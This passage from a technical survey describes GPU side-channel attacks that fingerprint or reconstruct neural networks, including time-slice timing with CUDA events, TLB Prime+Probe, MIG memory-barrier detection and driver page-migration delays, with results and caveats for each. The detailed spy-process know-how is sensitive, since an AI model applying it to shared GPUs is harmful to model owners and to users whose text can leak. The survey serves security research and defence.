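Anwar and colleagues extended the list of candidates to 90 networks, including BERT, GPT-2, Gemma and several vision transformers, and report 100% identification. However, 24 image networks appear twice in the list, once for PyTorch and once for TensorFlow. The results by classifier and feature cover 60 PyTorch networks, only four of which are language models.

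Telling a language model from an image classifier is fairly easy. In one pair of profiles, the image classifier GoogLeNet spent 32% of its GPU time in a Winograd convolution kernel, while the language model RoBERTa spent 45% in two matrix multiplication kernels. Testing many language models that use the same kind of block but differ in depth and width would be more informative. A list with ten language models, several from the same families, is a limited test of whether profiles can distinguish such similar models.

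Some newer language models cause another difficulty because the GPU's activity depends on the text as well as on the architecture. In these mixture-of-experts models, a block contains several alternative subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token to only some of them. *MoEcho* (2025), which aimed to learn about users' text, used NVIDIA's Nsight profiler on an A6000 and found that the number of threads in a kernel was perfectly correlated with the number of tokens sent to an expert. For someone trying to infer the architecture, this variation is noise, although readings from many texts might reveal how many experts there are.

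The same study also tested a measurement that doesn't need a profiler. The spy fills the GPU's shared third-level TLB, waits while the model produces one token, and checks which address translations are back in it. This revealed most of the sequence in which the model used its experts.

*Energon* used power and temperature readings for the whole GPU, which ordinary users can often get from NVIDIA's monitoring tool, nvidia-smi. The readings came only seven times a second, far too slowly to separate individual kernels. But during translation, power rose in steps as the decoder (the part that writes the output) processed a growing text, and networks with more layers used more power. From two-minute recordings on an A40, classifiers identified a language model's family with 95% accuracy and a vision model's family with 91%.

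*Energon* also reports 100% accuracy for the number of layers and attention heads. For the custom language models, the attack chose among nine configurations, so the result doesn't show that it could recover an arbitrary number of layers. NVIDIA responded that operators should disable these readings in sensitive settings, such as confidential computing and MIG.

### What could carry over to a neighbour

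The attackers need very different kinds of access:

| Study | What the attacker reads | Access in the attack scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Duration and memory traffic of each victim kernel, sometimes with addresses | Physical access to the device |
| O'Brien Weiss and colleagues | Names, counts and times of the victim's kernels | Running the victim's program under a profiler |
| Sun and colleagues | GPU traces of the compiled network | A way to obtain such traces |
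| *MoEcho* | Thread counts from a profiler, and the state of a shared TLB | Profiler access for the counts, a shared GPU for the TLB |
| *Energon* | Power and temperature of the whole GPU | An ordinary user account on the same GPU |

Kernel names are the least likely to carry over to a spy sharing the GPU, since the timings and cache misses it measures aren't labelled. Without names, the three best features in *EZClone* lose their meaning. A spy may be able to tell that the GPU was busy for 40 milliseconds, but not that 6 of them were spent on batch normalization.

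A neighbour could more plausibly measure durations, because it can sometimes detect when a victim's kernels start. But duration is only one of the five numbers that *DeepSniffer* uses for each kernel, so even exact durations would probably give a worse reconstruction than all five would.

When Hu and colleagues increased the random error in their measurements from 5% to 30%, their method's average layer error rate rose from 0.08 to 0.16. But each kernel still had its own entry in the sequence. When a spy process shares a time-sliced GPU with the victim, several short kernels can run in one turn and leave a single disturbance. The test therefore doesn't show how well the method would work on data collected by a spy process.

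A bus probe can also distinguish the victim's activity from that of other programs better than a spy process can. *Hermes Attack* (2020), which reconstructs networks from PCIe traffic, explains that an attacker can separate simultaneous tasks because each process has its own GPU context. A spy that measures a delay has no such marker, so it may be unable to identify which process caused the delay.

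Model identification is more likely than reconstruction to work when the attacker cannot profile the victim directly, because it needs only a few stable differences between the candidates. Nazaraliyev and colleagues built an identification attack for 20 large language models on the GH200 without profiling the victim's kernels. They used 65 features of the burst of activity when a model loads, including when the burst begins and how many regions of memory are active. These features describe how a model occupies memory, so they may help to recognise a known model but are unlikely to reveal the order of its layers.

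The adversarial-attack figures apply most directly to a neighbour on the same GPU, because the success rate depends on the substitute networks, not on how the attacker chose them. A neighbour who could tell only that the victim was some kind of ResNet could train the same substitutes as Hu and colleagues and expect a similar success rate, about 43% against ResNet-18.

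## Identifying models from time-slice lengths

In August 2026, Kim and colleagues at Korea University and the State University of New York at Binghamton published an attack in which a spy process measures only how long the victim's turns on a time-sliced GPU last. From a series of these measurements, the attacker could usually tell which of 20 image classifiers the victim was training. The attack doesn't use a profiler, performance counters or competition for a cache.

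Earlier attackers also used time-slicing, but only to help with other measurements. In Leaky DNN, for example, it gave the spy more frequent counter readings. Kim and colleagues believe they were the first to show that the schedule itself leaks sensitive information from real programs.

### Timing an empty loop

Attacks usually measure time on a GPU by running a thread that only counts upwards or by reading the GPU's clock. Neither method lets the spy measure another program's turn on GPUs of the Ada Lovelace generation, such as the RTX 4090, because both the count and the clock stop during that turn.

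Kim and colleagues used CUDA events instead. An event is a marker that a program places in its queue of GPU work, and CUDA reports the time between two events with a resolution of 0.5 microseconds. The spy places one event before a kernel and another after it. If the GPU switches to the victim before the kernel finishes, the time between the events includes the victim's turn.

The attacker's kernel runs an empty loop in a single thread. It doesn't access memory, so a victim that fills the caches or uses up the memory bandwidth hardly affects it, and any large delay must come from the scheduler. The attacker sets how long the kernel runs by changing the number of loop iterations.

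### The 2-millisecond limit

NVIDIA has not fully disclosed how long a turn lasts. To find out, Kim and colleagues ran the empty kernel alone and then beside a program that kept launching matrix multiplications of about 1.8 milliseconds each. They tried 20 kernel lengths from 0.5 to 10 milliseconds on an RTX 3080 and measured each 50 times.

| Length of the empty kernel when alone | Turns of the other program that it encloses |
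|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2.0 ms | 0 |
| 2.5 to 4.0 ms | 1 |
| 4.5 to 6.0 ms | 2 |
| 6.5 to 8.0 ms | 3 |
| 8.5 to 10.0 ms | 4 |

Kernels of up to 2 milliseconds took the same time in both conditions because they finished within a single turn. A 2.5-millisecond kernel took about 2 milliseconds longer beside the other program, because it used up its first turn and had to wait for a matrix multiplication before finishing in its second. The multiplication took 1.8 milliseconds, and overhead added about 0.2 milliseconds. A 4.5-millisecond kernel needed a third turn, so it waited twice.

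The group then repeated the measurement in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. The first delay appeared at 2.1 milliseconds, so they concluded that a turn lasts at most about 2 milliseconds. They found the same limit on an RTX 2080 Ti and an RTX 4090. The limit also appeared when the other program drew a rotating square instead of multiplying matrices, although those measurements were noisier.

*Berth* (Khodabandehlou, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence for this value. It reports that NVIDIA's driver sets each program's time slice to 2,048 microseconds on an A100, a data-centre GPU. If the driver uses the same time slice on the RTX 3080, that explains why a 2.0-millisecond kernel finished in one turn and a 2.1-millisecond kernel didn't.

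With one other program that always has work waiting, the number of turns n that a kernel of length s encloses is

n = ⌈s / 2.048 ms⌉ − 1

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The formula gives 1 for any length above 2.048 and up to 4.096 milliseconds. A 2.5-millisecond kernel is safely inside this range, so it encloses exactly one of the victim's turns.

An administrator can choose longer slices. Under two of NVIDIA's four settings on the A100, a program waited up to 34 and 43 milliseconds for its turn. A 2.5-millisecond kernel would finish within one turn under either setting, so it would not span any of the other program's slices. The attacker would need a much longer kernel.

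### Why turns differ in length

If every slice lasted exactly 2 milliseconds, the spy would get the same reading each time and learn nothing. In *Characterizing Concurrency Mechanisms for NVIDIA GPUs under Deep Learning Workloads*, Gilman and Walls (2021) concluded that slices have a fixed length of about 2 milliseconds. Their result would be correct for programs that always have enough work to fill a slice.

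Khodabandehlou and colleagues tested what happens when a program runs out of work. One program launched kernels of about 1 millisecond and paused after each, while a second program launched a tiny kernel at random moments. The tiny kernel took a median of 0.69 milliseconds to complete and never more than about 1.2. If the first program had kept its turn during the pauses, the tiny kernel would sometimes have waited nearly 2 milliseconds. The GPU must therefore switch as soon as a program has nothing left to run.

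In a second test, the first program ran matrix multiplications that took 61 milliseconds each. The tiny kernel then took up to 2.26 milliseconds, which is one full slice plus the time for a switch. So the GPU also interrupts a kernel that runs longer than its slice. A slice ends when the program runs out of ready work or after 2 milliseconds, whichever comes first.

In *Demystifying NVIDIA GPU Internals to Enable Reliable GPU Management*, Bakita and Anderson found the same kind of scheduling on nine NVIDIA GPU models released between 2016 and 2022, including the A100.

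When a neural network is training, the CPU prepares the images and launches the kernels, which the GPU executes. As long as the CPU stays ahead, kernels are waiting and the victim uses its full turn. If the GPU catches up, for example because a series of kernels is very short or the next batch of images isn't ready, the turn ends early. The pattern of turn lengths therefore depends on the network, but probably also on the speed of the CPU and storage.

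Training frameworks usually launch work well before the GPU is ready to run it, according to Khodabandehlou and colleagues, so most time slices in training should be full. Inference leaves the GPU idle more often. When a trained ResNet-50 processed eight images at a time on their A100, it kept the GPU busy for 68% of the 5.3 milliseconds that each request took.

### Measuring one turn at a time

If all of the victim's turns have length v, a kernel of length s gives the reading

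reading = s + n·(v + 0.2 ms)

The 0.2 milliseconds is the overhead for each turn enclosed. With a victim whose turns last 0.5 milliseconds, the three kernel lengths that Kim and colleagues compared give:

- 2.5 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 3.2 milliseconds
- 4.5 + 2 × (0.5 + 0.2) = 5.9 milliseconds
- 6.5 + 3 × (0.5 + 0.2) = 8.6 milliseconds

The measured times were close to these sums. The group attributes the 0.2 milliseconds to measurement overhead, but it may largely be the time the GPU needs to switch programs, since a switch on the A100 also took about 0.2 milliseconds.

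A longer kernel gives a larger delay, but that delay combines several of the victim's turns. A 4.5-millisecond kernel gives a reading of 6.9 milliseconds whether it encloses turns of 0.5 and 1.5 milliseconds or two turns of 1.0 millisecond. A 2.5-millisecond kernel encloses only one turn, so the attacker can find the turn's length by subtracting 2.7 milliseconds from the reading.

To choose among the three kernels, Kim and colleagues ran each one beside artificial victims whose kernels lasted 0.5 to 4.0 milliseconds, and took 2,500 measurements of every combination. The 2.5-millisecond kernel separated the victims clearly when the victim's kernel fitted into one turn.

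Longer victim kernels were harder to recognise. The GPU splits a 3-millisecond kernel into turns of about 2.1 and 0.9 milliseconds, so the spy's reading is either 4.8 or 3.6 milliseconds. A victim with a 0.9-millisecond kernel would also produce a reading of 3.6 milliseconds. A single reading is therefore ambiguous, but a series in which both values keep appearing points to the longer kernel.

The spy probably misses about half the turns of a busy victim. It waits for each kernel's result before launching the next, which briefly leaves it with no work on the GPU. The scheduler then gives the victim another turn, and no spy kernel spans that turn to measure it. If the victim fills all its turns, one measurement takes about 7 milliseconds, and the victim runs for about 4 of them.

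### Turn lengths during training

Kim and colleagues plotted 12,000 readings for each of eight networks in training on the RTX 3080. The patterns repeated as the training went on, and they differed between networks. Subtracting 2.7 milliseconds gives approximate lengths for the victim's turns:

| Network | Typical readings | Length of the victim's turn |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 and VGG-13 | Stretches near 4.5 ms, longer for VGG-13 | About 1.8 ms |
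| VGG-13 with batch normalization | The same, plus readings of 3.0 to 4.0 ms | Also 0.3 to 1.3 ms |
| ResNet family | Mostly 4.5 to 5.0 ms | About 1.8 ms up to the limit |

VGG-13's two extra layers lengthen its stretches of long turns. Adding batch normalization produced more short turns. Software can merge batch normalization into a neighbouring convolution for inference, but not during training, because the rescaling changes with every batch.

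Among the ResNets, most turns were nearly full length, so turn lengths differed little. The attacker had to rely more on how long each repeating stretch lasted. These stretches were longer in ResNeXt-50, which divides its blocks into 32 parallel paths, than in ResNet-50, and longest in Wide ResNet-50-2, which has twice as many filters in some layers.

The two ShuffleNets in the plots, by contrast, have the same number of layers but different numbers of filters. Their stretches were similar in length, but the readings within them differed. Kim and colleagues attribute this to ShuffleNet's design, which reduces memory use and computation.

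### The identification test

The attacker's list contained 20 networks from PyTorch's example program for training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs:

| Family | Networks | Main differences within the family |
|---|---|---|
| VGG | VGG-11, 13, 16 and 19, each with and without batch normalization | Number of layers, batch normalization |
| ResNet | ResNet-18, 34, 50, 101 and 152, two Wide ResNets, one ResNeXt | Number of layers, number of filters, parallel paths |
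| ShuffleNet V2 | Four sizes, from 0.5 to 2.0 | Number of filters |

On each of the three GPUs, the group first recorded the spy's readings during 100 training epochs of every network, or 2,000 epochs per GPU. Each epoch was one pass through 4,000 randomly chosen images. The group then used the recordings to train an LSTM with two layers of 128 units and one output for each network.

They then recorded another 50 epochs of each network, 1,000 in all, to test whether the LSTM could identify the network from a single epoch. In one version of the test, the victim trained on the same images as in the preparation, and in the other, on 4,000 images that the attacker had never profiled.

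| GPU | Victim's images | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti | Profiled | 94.90% | 95.40% | 94.40% |
| RTX 2080 Ti | New | 94.04% | 94.90% | 93.20% |
| RTX 3080 | Profiled | 93.73% | 92.50% | 95.00% |
| RTX 3080 | New | 93.53% | 92.30% | 94.80% |
| RTX 4090 | Profiled | 95.75% | 95.91% | 95.60% |
| RTX 4090 | New | 94.43% | 94.86% | 94.00% |
| Average | | 94.40% | 94.31% | 94.50% |

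(The paper prints 94.08% for the recall on the RTX 3080 with new images. Only 94.80% agrees with the F1 score in the same row and with the average, so two digits seem to have changed places.)

The attacker named the right network for 945 of 1,000 epochs, an average recall of 94.50%. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time. The paper doesn't give results for individual networks, so it is unclear whether the attacker mostly confused networks within a family, such as VGG-16 with VGG-19. Such errors would matter little to an attacker who wants to make adversarial examples.

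New images lowered the average F1 score only from 94.8% to 94.0%. The formulas for how much computation a layer needs predict a small difference. The result is still useful, since an attacker would rarely have the victim's training data.

The three machines ran drivers from October 2021, February 2023 and April 2025, all released after NVIDIA restricted access to performance counters. That restriction does not affect this attack.

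### Background programs

If a third program shares the GPU, the spy's kernel encloses one turn of the victim and one turn of the third program. Suppose that the victim's turn lasts 1.0 millisecond and the other program's 0.5. The reading is

2.5 + (1.0 + 0.2) + (0.5 + 0.2) = 4.4 milliseconds

which is the same as for a victim alone with a turn of 1.7 milliseconds. The spy can't tell how much of the delay each program caused.

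Kim and colleagues tested the effect on the RTX 4090, using images that the attacker had profiled. They ran one, two or three copies of a program from the Rodinia collection in the background, both while they prepared the classifier and during the attack. They also discarded the roughly 0.08% of readings that were longer than 5.3 milliseconds. These are the F1 scores:

| Background programs in the preparation | One during the attack | Two during the attack | Three during the attack |
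|---|---|---|---|
| One | 86.99% | 75.39% | 50.16% |
| Two | 69.47% | 82.82% | 70.84% |
| Three | 61.88% | 78.28% | 87.82% |

The average F1 score was 85.87% when the same number of background programs ran during preparation and the attack, and 67.67% when the number differed. On the same GPU without background programs, it was 95.75%. The lowest score, 50.16%, came from preparing with one program and attacking with three. Even then, the attacker identified the right network in about half of the epochs, ten times as often as by guessing.

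A mismatch between the background noise in training and during the attack reduced accuracy more than the noise itself. When the conditions matched, the attack worked slightly better with three background programs than with one. An LSTM can apparently learn to ignore a steady disturbance if the same disturbance is present in its training recordings.

Kim and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use NVIDIA's monitoring tool, nvidia-smi, to see how many processes are active and how busy the GPU is, and then adapt the attack. They did not test this. Training one classifier on recordings from all three noise levels would probably help an attacker who doesn't know the level, but the paper doesn't report testing this either.

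The background programs were all copies of the same program. On a real shared GPU, the other programs would differ from one another and start and stop unpredictably. The attacker could hardly reproduce that mixture in advance, so the 85.87% figure is optimistic for a busy server.

### Programs that share the GPU through MPS

The attack on training works only if the spy and the victim take turns on the GPU. Under MPS, both programs run inside the MPS server's context, and the hardware scheduler treats them as a single program, so it does not interrupt the spy's kernel to run the victim's.

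Kim and colleagues confirmed this by repeating the measurement with the matrix program under MPS. They found no sign that the two programs took turns, even when the empty kernel was 10 milliseconds long. The programs still compete for caches and memory under MPS. A single thread in an empty loop uses too little of either to measure that competition, so a spy would need a different kind of kernel.

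MPS handles only CUDA programs. A web browser draws its pages through graphics interfaces such as OpenGL, so it runs outside the MPS server and alternates with it on the GPU. A second experiment used the same method to identify which of 200 websites Chrome was displaying. The first guess was right in 92.11% of cases under ordinary time-slicing and 93.56% with MPS on.

An operator can also put some CUDA programs under an MPS server and leave others outside. Khodabandehlou and colleagues did this on their A100, grouping the urgent programs under MPS and running a training job in its own context. A spy outside the group would take turns with the group as a whole. It could still measure the length of the group's turns, but each length would reflect the combined work of all the group's programs.

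Kim and colleagues expect most training jobs to run without MPS, because users can usually fill the GPU by increasing the batch size.

### The cost to the victim

The spy's kernel does nothing useful, but the victim has to wait while it runs. *PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) used a spy adapted from Kim and colleagues' code and found that the victim's median latency on an A100 rose from 2,504 to 7,466 milliseconds.

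The slowdown should depend on how well the victim fills its turns. Suppose that the victim gets two turns of length v for each of the spy's 2.5-millisecond kernels, one inside the measurement and one between measurements. If switching takes no time, then

slowdown = (2.5 + 2v) / 2v

A victim slows down by a factor of about 1.6 if it uses its full turns, but by a factor of 3.5 if it runs out of work after 0.5 milliseconds, because the spy can use the GPU for up to 2 milliseconds every time the victim's queue is empty.

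An ordinary process sharing the GPU could also cause either slowdown. A process that always has work waiting would use all of its turns, slowing the victim by a factor of 2 in the first case and about 5 in the second. The spy slows the victim less than that because it gives up the GPU after each measurement.

### Whole epochs on a familiar machine

Each test recording covered exactly one epoch. The paper doesn't explain how a spy would detect where an epoch begins and ends. The spy would have to infer this from its own readings, perhaps from repeated patterns in them.

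The epochs in the test were also short, at 4,000 images each. ImageNet's standard training set has about 1.28 million images, so an ordinary epoch on it is about 320 times as long. An attacker might get around this by splitting a long recording into pieces, since the patterns repeat within an epoch, but Kim and colleagues tested only whole epochs.

Epochs of different networks also differ in length. ResNet-152 needs much more computation per image than the smallest ShuffleNet, and an attacker could tell the two apart from the length of an epoch alone. The paper doesn't report how accurate this attack would be. The LSTM read the measurements in windows of ten, but the paper doesn't explain how it combined the windows of an epoch, so it is unclear whether the classifier could use the total length.

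The attacker prepared on the same computer that the victim later used, with the same software. This probably matters, because turns end early when the CPU falls behind. The group varied the images but not the batch size, the image size or the framework. A victim with an unusual batch size might resemble a different network on the list.

The group ran all its experiments on its own machines and did not test the method on virtual machines or a commercial cloud. It expects the method to work on AMD and Intel GPUs, which also use time slices, and on computers with several GPUs, where the spy can choose which one to run on. The attacker has to run an ordinary program on the machine. A web page couldn't carry out the attack in practice, partly because the browser would probably remove the empty loop as useless code.

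The group published the code for its timing method, so other researchers can check the method, but withheld the trained classifiers to limit misuse. Secartifacts lists the code as having received the conference's artifact evaluation badge for being available, but not the badges for working as described or for reproducing the paper's results.

### Known networks, not layers

Kim and colleagues call their experiment model recovery, but it is model identification. The LSTM chooses among 20 names, so it would assign one of them even to a network outside the list. An attacker could ignore low-probability answers, but this might not exclude every unlisted network, because classifiers sometimes assign high probabilities to answers for inputs unlike their training data. The group didn't test any unlisted networks.

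The list consists of well-known convolutional networks, the newest from 2018. It contains no transformers, so it is an open question whether turn lengths would distinguish transformers of different depths and widths as well as they distinguish VGG-13 from ResNet-50.

Recovering individual layers from these readings would be much harder, because turns rarely end where a layer ends. A full turn gives the same reading whether it contains part of one large convolution or dozens of small kernels.

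A correct identification gives about 4.3 bits of information, compared with the roughly 42 bits needed to find VGG-16 among the candidates in *Cache Telepathy*.

Kim and colleagues write that they aimed to expose and validate a new source of leakage "rather than to present a more powerful attack". A list of 20 networks is sufficient for that purpose. The scores are far above chance on three generations of GPU, and the spy obtained them with timing functions available to any CUDA program.

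## Slowdown and cache measurements, with and without hardware partitions

Kim and colleagues' spy ran an empty loop so that the victim's use of caches and memory would hardly affect its measurements. Other researchers built spies that deliberately use the memory system and measure how much another process on the GPU disturbs them. Several of these spies identified the victim's network from a list without reading performance counters, but none of them recovered a network's layers.

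### One virtual machine timing another

In *Side Channel Attacks in Computation Offloading Systems with GPU Virtualization* (2019), Liu, Wei and colleagues ran the spy and the victim in separate virtual machines on one computer. The virtual machines shared an Intel HD530, a small GPU built into a desktop processor. The virtualization software blocked the spy from reading performance counters, so the group timed the spy's own work instead.

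The spy's kernel read a random element of an array in memory, squared it and wrote the result back. A program launched this kernel repeatedly and timed each run while the victim classified images with AlexNet, VGG-16, or version 1, 2 or 4 of GoogLeNet. For each network, the group made 1,000 recordings, each with 1,000 run times. They reduced each recording to 400 statistics, trained classifiers on 80% of the recordings and tested them on the rest.

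| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nearest neighbours | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| AdaBoost | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

AdaBoost's average precision, recall and F1 were 0.47, 0.60 and 0.50, which are the scores a classifier would get if it recognised two networks perfectly and gave the other three the same label. This suggests that AdaBoost could not tell three of the networks apart, presumably the versions of GoogLeNet. The random forest separated even these, so the run times contained enough information to distinguish related designs.

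What the run times measured is less clear. Liu and colleagues attribute the slowdown to competition for memory and compute units. But they also note that Intel's virtualization gives all the compute units to one virtual machine at a time, so part of the delay may have been the spy waiting for its turn. The run time of a kernel that both uses memory and waits for its turn doesn't distinguish the two effects.

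The group writes that an attacker can "steal others deep learning model" in this way, but the attacker only learned which of five published networks was running. The paper reports no test with a network outside those five, another batch size or a second computer. The result is still useful early evidence that timing works during inference, since most later time-slice results are for training.

### Filling a cache and timing the return

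Liu and colleagues' spy got one number from each kernel run. A spy can get more detail with Prime+Probe. It fills part of a cache with its own data, lets the victim run, and then times how long each piece of data takes to reread. A slow read means something has pushed that piece out of the cache.

If the spy fills a TLB instead, a slow read means that an address translation is missing. In *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, Zhang and colleagues timed 10,000 reads with the translation in a TLB and 10,000 with it in none, on an A30, a data-centre GPU. Nearly all reads took less than 850 clock cycles with the translation in a TLB and more than 1,250 without it. This gap is large enough that the spy can usually tell from a single read whether the translation was missing.

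Interpreting the results is harder. The spy in *Cache Telepathy* could count matrix blocks because the CPU library copied them one after another. On a GPU, thousands of threads work on many blocks at once, so the blocks' traces overlap before the spy finishes checking its data.

Large layers also leave similar traces. A layer that reads 60 megabytes and one that reads 600 could each push all the spy's data out of the H100's 50-megabyte L2 cache. The spy would have to check more often to tell them apart, but every check takes time and puts its data back in the cache.

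The number of threads matters less for a TLB because each entry covers a large region of memory. On the NVIDIA GPUs that Zhang and colleagues examined, an entry in the second- or third-level TLB covers 32 megabytes when the GPU uses 2-megabyte pages, so a thousand threads reading within that region occupy the same entry as one thread would.

The disadvantage is low resolution. A 3×3 convolution with 512 input and 512 output channels has 2,359,296 weights, which take up 9.4 megabytes as 32-bit numbers. Three such layers fit in the region of one entry, so a spy might detect that the victim had used the region, but not how many layers were in it.

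### Which experts a model uses

A TLB is better suited to a victim that uses different large pieces of memory at different times, as a mixture-of-experts model does. *MoEcho* tested one such model, DeepSeek-V2 Lite, on an RTX A6000. The model has 26 mixture-of-experts layers, each of which has 64 experts and sends every token to six of them.

One layer's experts span 65 of the 32-megabyte regions, and each expert lies across two neighbouring regions. The spy clears the third-level TLB, lets the model produce a token, and then reads one weight from each region. It counts an expert as active if the reads from both of that expert's regions are fast.

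Neighbouring experts cause errors because they share a region. In one example, the model used experts 3, 35, 38, 60, 62 and 63. Experts 60 and 62 had brought both of expert 61's regions into the TLB, so the spy wrongly listed expert 61 as used.

Other users of the same model caused more errors:

| Competing programs | Active experts identified correctly |
|---|---|
| 0 | 94.3% |
| 1 | 85.1% |
| 2 | 78.5% |
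| 3 | 68.3% |

A fourth program made no further difference, because the GPU ran at most three at once.

The spy reads the model's weights, which an ordinary neighbour can't do because its context has a separate address space. *MoEcho* assumes the spy and the victim share a model library. The attacker also has to run the same model beforehand to learn which experts respond to which words. The attack therefore starts from a known architecture and aims to learn about the user's text. With the TLB measurement, it recovered 82.5% of the words and word parts in the model's answers.

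*MoEcho*'s other GPU measurement, the thread counts from NVIDIA's Nsight profiler, does need performance counters. Competing programs don't disturb these counts because the profiler labels every kernel with its context, information that a spy doesn't get if it only times memory reads.

*MoEcho* states that Nsight doesn't require root access, but NVIDIA restricted access to the counters in 2019, so an ordinary user can take this measurement only where an administrator has allowed it.

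### What MIG stops

Gu and colleagues tested whether programs in different MIG instances can push each other's data out of the H100's L2 cache. They used the method from *INVALIDATE+COMPARE* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2024), which detects missing cache data without a timer. They ran reads, writes, kernel launches and memory-management calls in one instance. In the other, they filled every set of the cache partition and looked for missing data.

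Over 1,000 repetitions, the only activity that had an effect was a program destroying its context, which made the GPU empty the L2 cache of every instance. Programs usually destroy their context only when they exit, so MIG stops the usual cache attack. A spy could learn that a neighbour's program had ended, but little about the network it had run.

However, all instances on an A30 or A100 share the third-level TLB. Zhang and colleagues showed this by sending data between two cooperating programs in separate instances. The sender disturbed the TLB in a pattern, which the receiver read from its own delays. On a commercial cloud, they sent 31 kilobits per second with about 99.8% accuracy.

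Those figures don't measure how much a spy could learn from a victim that isn't cooperating, because the sender overfilled the TLB on purpose. An ordinary network rarely uses the third level, since the second-level TLBs on these GPUs each cover up to 64 gigabytes, enough for nearly every translation once a program has warmed up. When another customer's instance trained ResNet-50 during the cloud test, the transmission hardly changed, so a spy watching the same TLB would presumably have seen little of that training.

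Zhang and colleagues also report a preliminary attack that identified with 100% accuracy which of six machine-learning frameworks a neighbouring instance was using. The framework is the software that runs a network, so identifying it reveals even less than identifying the network by name. According to Gu and colleagues, the TLB method works only while a model is loading, and NVIDIA has said that its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, mitigates the problem.

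MIG instances also share the PCIe connection to the CPU. *Veiled Pathways* (2024) found several channels outside the SMs, some of which work between instances. The PCIe attacks need a victim that moves a lot of data, for example during training or because its model doesn't fit in GPU memory. Gu and colleagues point out that inference with a model that fits causes very little PCIe traffic.

### Detecting a neighbour's kernel launches

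Gu and colleagues identified networks across MIG instances in *Behind Bars* (USENIX Security 2026). Their spy detected the memory barriers that the victim's kernel launches trigger, rather than cache misses.

The group first noticed the barriers in a profiler. A kernel that only counted upwards caused about 2,000 L2 requests when the neighbouring instance was idle and about 43,000 when it was launching kernels continuously. Nearly all the extra requests were barriers. An ordinary user can't normally run the profiler, so the group looked for an effect on timing. One type of load took about 0.7% longer, or roughly 11 clock cycles out of 1,600. The group could see this small difference clearly because the timing of these loads is so regular.

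The victims were 20 language models from Hugging Face, a website that hosts published models. The group recorded each model 300 times with varying prompts, taking a measurement every 0.2 milliseconds for three seconds. A neural network trained on the recordings identified the models with an average F1 score of 94.28%.

The barriers contain much less information than a profile of the kernels. When the group changed the number of threads in the neighbour's kernels, the number of barriers stayed the same. It changed only with the frequency of the launches. A spy can therefore learn when kernels start, but not directly how much data they process or what they compute.

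Individual launches are also hard to separate. One inference with GPT-Neo 1.3B, one of the tested models, launches about 19,000 kernels. If the inference fits into a three-second recording, each measurement covers at least 1.3 launches on average. The classifier receives only every fifth measurement, so there are on average at least six launches for each value it gets. These values are enough to recognise a model's overall timing pattern but too coarse to list its kernels.

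Even a spy that detected every launch would probably make many mistakes reconstructing layers, as Li and colleagues' predictors did when given only exact kernel durations.

The conditions of the identification test also favoured the spy. The spy and the victim were the only programs on the GPU. The victim always used the same batch size; Gu and colleagues argue that small instances mostly serve single users, who would send one prompt at a time. With other programs running, the spy can't tell whose launches it is detecting. The group measured the effect of other programs only on communication between two cooperating programs, whose maximum transmission rate fell from 1.57 to 0.77 kilobits per second when two other programs each launched 3,000 kernels per second. They did not repeat the identification test with these other programs running.

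The attack also worked on an H200 but not on an A100 or A30, where kernel launches don't trigger these barriers. NVIDIA told the group that its newer Blackwell GPUs have stronger isolation between instances, which makes the signal harder to detect.

### Delays in moving memory pages

In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev and colleagues used the GPU driver, which MIG doesn't divide. On the GH200, the driver moves frequently accessed pages from CPU memory to GPU memory. The spy triggers such a move and keeps accessing the page until it has moved, which normally takes another 20 to 30 accesses. The move takes longer if the driver is busy with a neighbour's work, such as a memory allocation or a kernel launch.

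The group placed the spy and the victim in separate MIG instances and gave the spy only ordinary user rights. The victim ran one of 20 small language models, the largest with about 3 billion parameters. Several pairs came from the same family, such as the 125-million and 1.3-billion-parameter versions of GPT-Neo. Five types of classifier reached F1 scores between 91.9% and 93.7%.

| | Gu and colleagues | Nazaraliyev and colleagues |
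|---|---|---|
| GPU | H100 | GH200 |
| What delays the spy | Barriers from the victim's kernel launches | A busy driver |
| Candidates | 20 language models | 20 language models |
| Recordings per model | 300, of 3 seconds each | 100, of 48 seconds each |
| F1 | 94.28% | 91.9% to 93.7% |

Nazaraliyev and colleagues call their attack "architecture" fingerprinting, but the classifier only chooses a name from the list. The signal would be a poor basis for reconstructing layers, because it reflects how a program interacts with the driver and the operating system. The group also used the same measurement to identify which of 25 CPU-only benchmark programs a neighbour was running, with an F1 score of up to 89.0%.

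Much of the information about a language model may come from its start-up. The paper's example plots show the period when the victim creates its GPU context, and a separate test relied on the burst of activity while the model loads. The group reports no identification test on a model that was already running when the recording began, so the scores may not apply to a server that loads its model once and then answers requests for days.

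For the separate test, the group trained a classifier on recordings from a GH200 on CloudLab, a research cloud, and tested it on recordings from a machine at Lambda, a commercial provider, with different driver and CUDA versions. The classifier identified the right model in 72% of 400 recordings, which is well below the scores on a single machine but more than 14 times the rate expected from guessing. This setup is also closer to a real attack, in which the attacker may be unable to train the classifier on recordings from the victim's machine.

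When two cooperating programs used driver delays to send messages, only about half of the attempts succeeded, because the researchers could not control how busy the driver was.

Giving each customer a separate driver might reduce the leak. NVIDIA's vGPU software does this on some systems, but not on ARM-based ones such as the GH200. Nazaraliyev and colleagues caution that the delays might then appear in the software that manages the virtual GPUs. They also cite MIGraine, an attack that uses page faults to leak information between MIG instances even when each instance is a separate virtual GPU.

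Information can also leak between separate GPUs. Gu and colleagues cite *Spy in the GPU-box*, which showed cache attacks from one GPU on another. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) inferred the length of a language model's answers from delays in CPU memory shared by two GPUs.

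## Rewriting networks to hide their architecture

The attacks described so far work because a network's layers determine what work the GPU does. A network's owner can weaken that link by rewriting the network so that it produces the same outputs but gives the GPU different work. Researchers call this obfuscation. The owner can apply it to a finished network without new hardware or help from the cloud provider, but the rewritten network usually runs more slowly.

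### Two changes worked by hand

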